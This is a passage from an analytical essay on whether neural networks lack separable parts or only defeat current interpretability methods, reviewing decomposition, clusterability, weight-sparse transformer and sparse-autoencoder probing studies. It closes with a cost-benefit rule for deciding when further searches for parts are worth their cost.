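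Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard would still eliminate many of the rival logic-gate interpretations. In the XOR network with two neurons, someone who says that the first neuron counts the ones gets every activation right, while someone who calls it an OR gate ignores the difference between activations of 1 and 2. But if we keep asking for more precision, we eventually get a complete record of the network's arithmetic, which is unique but explains very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision the interpreter needs and which concepts she already has, so their view allows several good explanations of a network, as long as they all approximate the same computation.

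### A verdict for a stated purpose

Even if parts depend on the researcher's purpose, the integrated verdict isn't empty. The purpose helps to fix the four settings that the ontological reading needs, such as which parts are admissible, and once these are fixed, the verdict is true or false whatever the researcher believes. Suppose an engineer wants to divide the layer with matrix W between two chips that can exchange very little data, with one neuron on each chip. For her, neurons are the only admissible parts, and the layer isn't separable. A colleague who wants to adjust the sum of the outputs without affecting their difference can use directions, and finds two parts.

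Even when the purpose is fixed, calling a network integrated could be a claim about the network or about the methods used on it. If the engineer's search fails on a larger network, either no division suits her purpose or she has missed one. Pluralism therefore implies that calling a network integrated is incomplete without a purpose, but the claim still has content once a purpose is specified.

The verdict that a network is integrated is stronger if it covers more purposes. Suppose researchers want to predict a model's mistakes, edit one fact without changing others, and detect deception. If they state what each purpose requires, then saying that no division meets any of these requirements is a substantial claim about the model. The claim can't cover every purpose, because a purpose that allowed arbitrary mappings would make parts trivial to find.

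If a purpose requires a division that a person can understand, the verdict is still factual, but it depends on the investigators as well as the network.

### No good decomposition or too many

When researchers keep finding different parts in a network, it may have no good decompositions or many, so their disagreement doesn't show that the network is integrated. The four rooms of Simon's house, for example, can be grouped into two pairs in three ways. These pairings are equally bad if heat passes equally easily between all the rooms, and equally good if no heat passes between any of them. No pairing stands out in either case, but the house is highly integrated in the first and consists of four independent rooms in the second.

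A researcher needs to know how good each decomposition is, as well as whether the decompositions agree. On the ontological reading, an integrated network has no acceptable division into parts. One acceptable division is therefore enough to refute the claim that a network is integrated, and the claim is still false if there are several that are incompatible with one another. Pluralists and realists can agree on this even if they disagree about whether one of those divisions is the true one.

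Méloux and colleagues found very large numbers of explanations for many of their XOR networks, but they left some networks out of these counts because they found no valid explanation for them. If any of these networks deserve to be called integrated, it is the ones left out, and even then only with respect to logic gates as parts. For example, a neuron that counts ones has a clear job, but a description that allows only zeros and ones as values would be incomplete.

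## How could the two readings be told apart in a real network?

When researchers find no acceptable way to divide a network, they have to work out whether the cause is the network or their search. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, attribute it to the network. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and concluded that image classifiers resist decomposition because of how they represent information.

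### One component for each class

Lee and colleagues try to divide a classifier into one component per class. Each component is a copy of the network with some neurons removed, and its output is a score for its own class. All the components receive the same input, and the class with the highest score wins. The network counts as decomposable if the components meet three conditions:

- Together, they disagree with the original network on at most 10 per cent of borderline inputs.
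- No two components overlap by more than 0.5. The overlap is the number of neurons that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains.
- Each component is at least 30 per cent smaller than the original network.

An input is borderline if the network's two highest logits are close together. Lee and colleagues use the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap, because a damaged network often still gets the easy inputs right. The limit on overlap rules out the trivial solution in which every component is nearly the same network.

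These conditions fix most of the settings that the ontological reading needs. The admissible parts are groups of neurons or, in some image networks, channels (sets of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image). The tolerance is 0.1, and the inputs are the borderline ones. The limit on overlap stands in for the bound β, although it restricts how many neurons the components share rather than how strongly they affect each other.

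To find the components, Lee and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and train a *mask* for each class, which switches each neuron or channel on or off. Training favours masks that preserve the network's decisions about that class while switching off half of the neurons. This training needs many borderline inputs, so they alter an input until the network's answer changes. They then test the midpoint between two inputs with different answers, and repeat the test on the half where the answer changes. After ten steps, the two inputs are about a thousand times closer together.

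BERT-small, a small language transformer, passed on DBPedia-14, a task with 14 subject categories. Its components disagreed with the original on 5.2 per cent of borderline inputs, and the largest overlap between components was 0.363. The same kind of model failed on AG News, which has four news topics, with disagreement on 21.3 per cent of borderline inputs. Two image models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their components were distinct but changed too many answers. Masks that removed single weights instead of whole neurons or channels could preserve the answers, but the resulting components overlapped almost completely.

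Lee and colleagues conclude that decomposability is "governed by representation structure rather than the decomposition method itself".

### A pass that depends on the starting point

The researchers' own results on DBPedia-14 make this conclusion doubtful. In the successful run, training started from masks that treated all neurons alike. When they kept the network, task and thresholds the same but started from masks that favoured neurons with large weights, disagreement rose to 12.7 per cent and the largest overlap to 0.922, so the network failed both conditions. If they had tried only the second starting point, they would have had the same grounds for calling this network indecomposable as they have for the image models.

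The evidence about the image models is stronger than a single failed run would provide, because Lee and colleagues also varied the starting point, the number of neurons removed and the size of the units. But they looked for one component per class in every variant, and in none of these experiments did they measure how often the search finds such components in an image network that has them.

The comparison between language and vision is also weak. The language model passed one of its two tasks, and the image models were tested on different data. Lee and colleagues suggest that each component may have more to represent when there are only four classes, but they acknowledge that AG News and DBPedia-14 differ in other ways too. The components in the AG News test were half the size of the network, although the definition allows larger ones.

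Even the successful result is less clear than it looks. Two random halves of a network's neurons share a quarter of the neurons and together cover three quarters, an overlap of 0.33. The most similar pair of components on DBPedia-14 had an overlap of 0.363, so the components weren't much more distinct than random halves. They couldn't have been much more distinct, because among any 14 halves of the same network, at least one pair must overlap by 0.30 or more. One component also disagreed with the original network in 51 per cent of the borderline cases that tested it, so it had hardly captured a separate task. The combined answer can still be right if the other components' scores make up for such errors.

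### Parts that several classes share

A more basic problem is that a network can have clear parts that don't correspond to classes. Suppose an image network has 100 neurons and distinguishes cats, dogs, deer and horses. Sixty neurons detect edges, fur and legs, and the other 40 combine this information, ten for each animal. The network divides into five parts, one that detects features and four that use them. But a component for cats needs the 60 feature neurons plus the ten for cats, and a component for dogs needs the same 60 plus its own ten. The two components share 60 of the 80 neurons they cover together, an overlap of 0.75, so the network fails the test.

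Lee and colleagues interpret this pattern as entanglement, since the classes depend on the same features. That is reasonable from an engineer's point of view, because an engineer can't check or replace the cat component in this network without touching the dog component. The ontological reading, however, is that the network has no separable parts of *any* admissible kind, and a shared feature detector would be such a part.

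Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a 2021 study of such detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Cammarata and colleagues followed the weights backwards from neurons that detect curves and sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families. They found a sequence that nobody had designed into the network, in which early neurons respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

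Cammarata and colleagues then tested their account by setting the weights of a blank network by hand, following the proposed steps. They showed this network the same artificial images as InceptionV1, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. This is strong evidence for the decomposition, because a wrong account would probably have produced neurons that behave differently.

The result covers one function in the early layers of one network, so the rest of InceptionV1 might still be hard to divide. It also doesn't show what ResNet-34 does on CIFAR-10. But curves occur in photographs of many kinds of object, so a search for one component per class would count the curve detectors as overlap. We should therefore expect such a search to fail on an image network built out of shared features, whether or not those features are easy to separate.

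### The argument from dense wiring

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) argues, without running a search, that finding the meaningful subgraphs of a dense network is intractable. It counts a model as explainable if someone can divide it into subgraphs, say what each does, and explain how they combine. Its example is a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. This network has 336 connections (4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16), and so 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible sets of connections. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring doesn't indicate which sets are meaningful.

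This number counts the candidates but doesn't show whether any of them is a good division. A sparse network with 336 connections has exactly as many subsets, yet Merry and colleagues think sparse networks may be explainable. A large number of candidates doesn't make a search hard either. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order 100 names, but a computer alphabetizes them almost instantly because it doesn't try each one.

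Dense wiring can also be an effect of the chosen coordinates. The matrix W from earlier has no zero entries, but its cross-connections disappear when we describe the inputs by their sum and difference. A standard algorithm finds these coordinates without listing any subgraphs. Merry and colleagues say that their criterion is sufficient but not necessary for explainability, so a network that fails it could still be explainable.

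### Six tests and what each reading predicts

Better evidence would come from tests whose results depend on which reading is true. The table is for cases where researchers have already searched a network for parts and found none.

| Test | Prediction if there are no separable parts | Prediction if the methods missed them | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow other kinds of part | Every reasonable kind fails | At least one kind succeeds | Yes, with neurons, directions and pieces of the weights |
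| Improve the method | The unexplained remainder levels off | The remainder keeps shrinking | Yes, for sparse autoencoders; some of it levelled off |
| Plant parts in a matched network | The method finds the planted parts | The method misses the planted parts too | Only in small or artificial networks |
| Compare with random networks | The network has no more structure than a random one | The network has more structure than a random one | Yes, for image classifiers, with mixed results |
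| Prove a lower bound on the error | A proof rules out every division of a stated kind | A better search finds a division, so no proof is possible | Only for very small networks |
| Train a sparse network to do the same task | Its parts have no counterparts in the original | Its parts match parts of the original | In part, for small models and two tasks |

These predictions aren't equally reliable. For example, a remainder can level off because all the methods miss the same things, and a network can have more structure than a random one without having separable parts. Only a proof could establish the ontological reading by itself, and only for the kind of part it covers.

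### Allowing other kinds of part

Researchers have run this test more often than the others. When they analyzed directions instead of single neurons, many mixed responses resolved into recognizable features, and when they decomposed the weights, they found parts that cut across attention heads. Both results overturned negative findings about a narrower class of parts. In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted that a map of components would help people understand a deep network, because the network's functional units are so small, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that her objection applies to single neurons, and that circuits and patterns of activation are better units.

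The size of the unit can matter even without a change of coordinates. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) argues that researchers can miss modules if they only group whole neurons, since two modules may use different weights of the same neuron. It therefore keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a mask over individual weights, which removes those that a chosen sub-task doesn't need. To see whether the remaining weights serve *only* that sub-task, the experimenter inverts the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring the others. If they do, the network should fail at the chosen sub-task but still do the other one.

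This second step would help with the animal classifier. Inverting the mask for cats removes the 60 feature neurons, so the network fails on all four animals. Removing only the ten neurons for cats affects only cats. An experimenter could infer from these two results that the network has both a shared part and a part for cats. With only an overlap score of 0.75, she would know just that the components have a lot in common.

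If searches for parts among neurons, channels and single weights all fail, the failures are overlapping evidence, because all three searches use the coordinates in which the designers defined the network. All three could miss a part that is a direction across many neurons.

### Improving the method

If a method misses parts because it is too small or poorly trained, improving it should reduce what it leaves unexplained. If some of the computation has no parts, the unexplained amount should level off instead, but it is hard to tell a slow decline from one that will stop.

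Suppose a researcher trains three dictionaries, each ten times larger than the one before, and the unexplained share of the variance falls from 40 to 30 to 25 per cent. The improvement halves, from 10 points to 5, and if it keeps halving, the unexplained share will never fall below 20 per cent. If the third value had been 22.5 per cent, each share would be three quarters of the previous one, and if that pattern continued, the unexplained share would approach zero. The two patterns differ by only 2.5 points at the third dictionary, easily within the variation between training runs. At the seventh, the unexplained shares would be about 20 and 7 per cent, but that dictionary would be a million times larger than the first.

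Engels and colleagues came closest to this test when they found a component of the error in the middle layers that didn't shrink as their dictionaries grew. This is the best evidence for the ontological reading from a real language model, but all their dictionaries were trained to find sparsely active directions. The constant error shows that larger dictionaries of this kind won't remove it. It would be stronger evidence for the ontological reading if methods with different assumptions left the same part of the activations unexplained.

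Running the method on matched networks with planted parts would help to show what a constant remainder means. If the remainder also levels off in a network made entirely of known parts, its levelling off in the real network isn't evidence of integration. But nobody has yet planted parts in a network similar enough to a large language model for the result to carry over with confidence.

### Comparing with random networks

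Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether trained networks fall into groups of neurons more readily than random ones. They treated each network as a graph in which the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them.

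They scored each division by its *n-cut*, where lower is better. For each group, they divided the strength of the links leaving the group by the total strength of the links attached to its neurons, then added up the results. In the house with two flats, the links attached to each flat's rooms have a total strength of 2.08, of which 0.08 leads to the other flat. The n-cut is therefore 0.08/2.08 + 0.08/2.08, or about 0.08. Wrongly pairing each room with one from the other flat raises it to 1.96.

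Even a network with random weights can be divided better in some ways than in others, especially when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For each trained network, Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 or more copies and shuffled the weights within each layer. The copies have the same weights, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than every copy, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible.

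The results varied with the type of network and how it was trained. The researchers tested six networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and all six, including ResNet-34, were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. But VGG networks, another family of image classifiers, mostly did no better than their copies when trained on CIFAR-10. They reliably beat their copies only when training included dropout and the researchers then pruned the network, setting most of its weights to zero. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reported that only one of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 beat all its shuffled copies, and that five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

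A network can be clearly more modular than its copies and still be far from modular. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with dropout and pruning, then divided each into ten groups. Every network was more modular than all 320 of its copies. But on average about 67 per cent of the link strength attached to a group led outside it, compared with 74 per cent in the copies. The earlier study therefore calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

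Filan and colleagues also looked for signs that the groups are related to the computation. They put two digits side by side in an image and trained some networks to output the last digit of their sum, which a network can do by identifying each digit separately and then combining the results. Other networks were given two images of the same digit and trained to identify it. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained on sums were more clusterable than the others, as one would expect if separate groups handled the two digits, though their n-cuts weren't lower in absolute terms. In experiments with random images and labels, clusterability grew along with the network's ability to learn the data, which suggests that it isn't just a by-product of repeated weight updates.

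An n-cut can also be misleadingly low. Some networks scored almost zero because a few small groups of neurons had become nearly disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained these networks. The measure uses only the weights between neurons, so it can't detect parts that are directions. For example, W's two independent parts would look like two heavily cross-connected neurons.

A positive result in this test therefore shows that training has organized the network, but not that the groups have distinct functions. A negative result, which most of the CIFAR-10 networks gave, is expected if the ontological reading is right, but also if the network has parts that share neurons.

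### Proving that no division works

Every test so far leaves open the possibility that a better search would find a division with an error within the tolerance. A lower bound on the error would rule this out for a given kind of division if the bound were above the tolerance.

For some kinds of division, such a proof takes only four runs of the network. Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether a network's score f for an image is the sum of two parts, one depending only on the left half and the other only on the right. She takes two images, with halves (a, b) and (a′, b′), and makes two more by exchanging their right halves. If f were such a sum, the two original scores would have the same total as the two exchanged ones, as in the argument about XOR. If the network's scores are 9 and 8 for the originals and 3 and 2 for the exchanged images, the totals are 17 and 5. Whatever the two parts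 are, the errors of their sum on the four images must add up to at least 12, so at least one error is 3 or more.

If the tolerance is 1, this result means that no improvement in methods will produce an acceptable division of this kind that covers these images. But the kind is narrow, because XOR fails the same test even though two neurons with statable roles can compute it. A bound that also ruled out divisions whose parts pass information to each other would be much more informative and much harder to prove.

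With very small networks, a computer can check every possibility instead. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a classifier with 16 neurons and two classes has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible masks for each component, so there are about 4.3 billion pairs of components, which is few enough to check. If no pair met the conditions on a fixed set of inputs, the failure would be a fact about the network. With 100 neurons there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs, so the check would need a mathematical shortcut.

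The small XOR networks for which Méloux and colleagues found no valid explanation are candidates for a proven negative of this sort, at least when the parts are logic gates. No comparable result exists for a language model, and none seems likely soon, because it is hard to prove that large functions lack small circuits.

### Training a network to be sparse

Researchers can train a network in a way that encourages separate parts, then compare it with an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so the model can't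 easily spread one concept over many neurons.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

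One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the value of the second to the current position, which determines the answer. The circuit's components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, so some of the components contribute to other tasks too, but that is few enough connections to examine one by one.

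Gao and colleagues report, however, that in circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. They chose three simple-looking circuits to interpret by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

These results show that a network can do these tasks with separable parts while predicting code as well as a dense network does. They don't show that the dense network works the same way. The dense network's larger circuits don't show that it is integrated, either. Gao and colleagues measured circuits in both networks by neurons and similar units, and if the dense network's features are directions, a circuit made of neurons will be larger than it needs to be.

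For models of a fixed size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens prediction, although larger models can do better on both. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This extra computation isn't a measure of integration, because computer hardware handles scattered non-zero weights inefficiently and many neurons in the sparse models stopped contributing during training. Some of it may still be needed because sharing neurons is essential to how dense networks work.

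A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. It had a language model write a short description of when a weight matters, then checked the description on new text. According to the summary at the machine-learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, 17 to 35 per cent of the non-zero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense ones. Single weights are therefore poor units for interpreting a dense model, but most of them weren't interpretable in the sparse models either.

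### From the sparse network back to the dense one

Evidence about a dense network has to come from that network. Gao and colleagues obtained some by accident while studying how a sparse model closes lists in Python. The model has to detect when one list is inside another, because the end then needs two closing brackets. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough.

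The researchers realized that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, which is above the threshold, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is below it. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests the dense models take a similar average, although a different mechanism might also do badly on long lists.

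The more direct test uses *bridges*, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a bridge at each stage of the computation, so that a run could start in one model, continue in the other, and still give the dense model's predictions. They then changed a single number in the sparse model, translated the change into the dense model's activations, and looked at the effect on the dense model's answer.

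In the quotation task, the chosen number records which kind of mark opened the text. The models were given text that began with a double mark, and shifting this number towards its value for a single mark made the dense model much more likely to close with a single mark. In a second task, the model had to end a line with a colon after "while True" but not after "return True". Shifting the corresponding number made a colon more likely after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

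The method-limit reading predicts this kind of result. A simple change in the sparse model corresponds to a direction in the dense one, and that direction affects the answer as expected. But Gao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. It covers two hand-picked numbers in four-layer models, and controlling an answer through a direction doesn't show that the dense model computes it by the same steps as the sparse one. They also trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The bridge that carries changes into the dense model is linear, so it at least can't store arbitrary answers the way Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps can.

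A stricter version of the test would translate a whole circuit into the dense model, remove everything outside it, and check whether the model can still do the task. If this worked for many tasks, it would refute the ontological reading for the computations behind them. If it failed even though the sparse circuits worked well, the dense model might use its parts differently or have no parts at all. The failure could be informative only if the bridge had already recovered planted circuits from a dense model. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

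## What does each reading imply for further interpretability research?

Calling a network integrated can mean that it has no separable parts or that researchers' tools are too weak to find them. The first reading doesn't imply that researchers should stop looking for such parts, and the second doesn't imply that they should build better tools.

The ontological reading always concerns some class of parts and some bound on their interaction, which the first half leaves out. Researchers who establish that a network has no separable groups of neurons have a reason to stop grouping neurons, but the network may still have separable directions or be nearly decomposable. Even if no division works, some explanations don't divide a system into parts.

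The second half leaves out the effort involved. Weak tools justify more work only if better ones are likely to succeed with an amount of effort that the result is worth. Someone who loses a coin in a field and has only a poor metal detector may be right to go home, even though she knows the coin is there.

### Explaining a network without parts

One kind of explanation uses statistics of the whole system. In Rathkopf's epidemic, for example, the share of long-range contacts explains how fast the disease spreads. Engineers can similarly use a language model's number of weights and its amount of training text and computation to estimate how well it will predict text, without needing to know what happens inside it.

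Another kind describes how the whole system changes over time. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and repairs damaged ones. Each neuron has the value 1 or −1, and each pair of neurons i and j has a connection of strength wᵢⱼ. To store a pattern, the designer adds sᵢsⱼ to every wᵢⱼ, where sᵢ is neuron i's value in that pattern, so every connection contributes to every memory. When the network runs, one neuron at a time takes the sign of its weighted input. Hopfield defined the *energy* of the network's state as

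E = −(the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs).

The energy falls whenever an update changes a neuron, so the network must eventually settle. With three neurons and the single stored pattern (1, 1, −1), the connections are w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1, and the pattern has an energy of −3. If noise flips the first neuron, the energy rises to 1. That neuron then receives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it returns to 1, restoring the pattern.

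The energy explains why the network repairs its memories, and this explanation doesn't assign a job to any neuron or connection. But the example doesn't confirm the ontological reading, because someone who accepts directions as parts could count each stored pattern as a part.

A network's training history can also explain what it does. In a series of informal updates, Engels and others at Google DeepMind trace most safety-relevant properties of Gemini, Google's main language model, to supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A developer who knows this can try to remove the examples responsible for a property without knowing where in the network that property is. But she can't predict from the history alone how the property will affect the model's response to an unfamiliar prompt.

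*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that such coarse explanations may be the best available for advanced AI. The interaction between an AI agent and its surroundings may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the most efficient way to find out what will happen is to let it happen. If so, even detailed knowledge of the agent's internals would give few reliable predictions. But a system can be irreducible and still have obvious parts, as seems to be true of some grids of identical cells that each follow one simple rule. The argument is therefore a reason to expect less benefit from finding parts, even if they exist.

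### A rule for deciding

Whether to continue a search depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the network has parts of the kind sought, s the chance that the next method finds them if they exist, V the value of finding them, and C the cost of the attempt. The search is worth continuing if

p × s × V > C.

If s is 0.3 and p is 0.5, the chance of success is 0.15, so the parts must be worth at least 6.7 times the cost. If p is 0.17, as it was after three independent failures in the earlier example, the parts must be worth about 20 times the cost.

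The ontological reading lowers the probability that the network has parts (p), and the method-limit reading lowers the probability that a method would find them if they exist (s). Both can reduce the chance of success, p × s, by the same amount. Suppose one researcher is certain that parts exist but thinks her method has a 5 per cent chance of finding them, while another has a perfect method but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that parts exist. They have equal reason to try. If they fail, though, the second will know that there are no parts, while the first will have learned nothing about the network.

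V has to be the *additional* value compared with the best method that takes fewer resources. If we can already learn why a model misbehaved by reading its written reasoning, finding the responsible neurons adds little. C should likewise include whatever the same people could have achieved on another project.

A failed search also has value if it changes what researchers do next, and a failure by a better method makes it much clearer when to stop. Suppose we ignore false alarms and start again at p = 0.5. If a search with s = 0.3 fails, p falls to 0.41, and another attempt with s = 0.3 is justified only if success would be worth at least 8.1 times the attempt's cost. If a search with s = 0.95 fails, p falls to 0.05, and the required multiple for that same next attempt rises to 70.

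For this reason, measuring a method's detection rate can be worth more than using the method immediately. Suppose a search costs $10 million, success would be worth $60 million, and p is 0.5. The researchers think s is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1. Using the average, 0.35, they expect a return of $10.5 million, which is a gain of $0.5 million after the cost of the search. If they first spend $1 million testing the method on networks with planted parts, they can find out which value is right. If s is 0.6, they go ahead with the search and expect to gain $8 million. If it is 0.1, they cancel. The average gain is $4 million, or $3 million after paying for the test, which is six times the gain without it.

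The rule so far treats success as all or nothing, but a partial decomposition can be useful too. If a complete decomposition is worth 100 units and has a 1 per cent chance, while a partial one is worth 10 and has a 40 per cent chance, the partial one contributes four times as much to the expected value. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He acknowledges that many others hoped for "enumerative safety", an account of a model's internals complete and accurate enough to support claims about everything the model might do. For that purpose, a list covering 90 per cent of a model's mechanisms may be worth little, because a dangerous mechanism could be in the other 10 per cent.

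### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an attempt to measure V directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, they should already help with some task people care about for other reasons. They chose the task of detecting prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by *jailbreaks*, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

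One study compared two ways of classifying prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer's activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. A *sparse probe* does the same with only a few items from an autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected linear probes to pick up accidental cues in the training prompts and so do worse where those cues were missing. Sparse probes, limited to a few meaningful concepts, should have had less opportunity to pick up such cues.

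They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts were deliberately misleading, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. On the new set, the linear probe had about a 0.999 probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

The sparse probes did worse. A probe using a single dictionary item could not fit the training prompts. Probes using about 20 items could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new set. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team gave a full linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score on the new set fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

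The autoencoders did help clean up the data. One dictionary item turned out to separate the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed such cues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel study on many datasets, in which sparse probes rarely performed best. Simple methods could also detect the accidental cues. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that several early results looked promising for autoencoders until the researchers searched hard for a strong alternative. The two studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent, but other groups reported similarly disappointing results in removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

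### What the failed probes are evidence of

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would fail. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental cues as well as it represents the relevant concepts, so choosing only a few items gives no protection against those cues. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these explanations and find it hard to draw a clear conclusion.

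The model could have separable parts under any of these explanations. On the first, it has parts, but they don't match a category people have defined for their own purposes. The next two describe limits of the method. The linear probe's success shows that one direction carries enough information to identify harmful prompts, but not that the model uses that direction as a unit.

Marks objects that the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders decompose activations correctly. He argues that sparse probes might not generalize much better than ordinary ones even with a perfect decomposition. If he is right, their failure should barely change our confidence in the dictionary. For example, if sparse probes have a 30 per cent chance of beating ordinary ones when the dictionary is complete and a 10 per cent chance when it isn't, their failure lowers the probability of a complete dictionary only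 from 0.5 to 0.44.

He does think such results should affect how much people value interpretability. When a simple method that involves no understanding does a task better, understanding is less necessary for that task than researchers believed. The experiment is mainly evidence about V in the rule, and it provides little evidence about p, the probability that parts exist.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while still using them to explore models and debug data. They based this decision on both the probe results and the accumulation of failed applications, arguing that if current autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing uses for them. They also doubted whether a set of "true concepts" exists at all, but their decision doesn't depend on whether it does.

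### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) drew a broader conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to specific neurons and circuits rests on a mistaken assumption, and that funders should put less money into it.

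Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument starts from complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists look for regularities above the level of single molecules, and most psychologists look for them above the level of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend the same for AI, and favour *representation engineering*, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest.

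This is a good argument against choosing single neurons as parts, but a weaker one against decomposition in general. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into large parts, such as fronts, storms and pressure systems. A pattern across many neurons is often a direction in activation space, which much current work accepts as a kind of part, so representation engineering can also count as a search for parts.

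Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size that a large model is unlikely to have an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short existed, the model could probably be far smaller and just as good. Shorter explanations also tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But people can understand a technical manual one chapter at a time, without keeping all of it in mind. If a network's explanation can be divided the same way, its total length matters much less. Whether it can depends on whether the network is decomposable, so the argument from size can't settle that question.

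The track record of interpretability methods is more relevant to investment. Hendrycks and Hiscott review a decade of methods that looked promising at first. One produces *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. The components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

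These failures are limited evidence about p, because many of the methods had low or unknown detection rates. They are more direct evidence about s, since anyone estimating how likely the next method is to succeed should take into account how often similar hopes have failed. Hendrycks and Hiscott use both readings without separating them. They describe the existence of human-graspable processes in AI as an assumption, which points to the ontological reading, but they also call a complete account "intractable", which requires only that nobody can find one.

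Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, disputes the claim that the field has produced no returns. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he credits the field with several practical improvements. For example, the discovery of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, led to better designs for another family of language models. Such gains increase V even if no one ever decomposes a whole network.

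### Reasons to keep looking for parts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in April 2025 for more investment in interpretability, which he describes as in a race with the growing power of AI models. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hopes for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also mentions problems that opacity causes outside safety. Developers can't use a model for decisions that the law requires them to explain, and scientists get accurate predictions about DNA and proteins without learning much biology from them. Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient.

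His optimism relies on the method-limit reading, since a better scanner is useful only if there is something for it to show. The urgency increases V in the rule, because more powerful systems can do more harm, but it also means that s must be the chance of success *in time*. A method might have a 60 per cent chance of finding the parts within ten years but only a 20 per cent chance within three. If the dangerous systems arrive in three years, s is 20 per cent.

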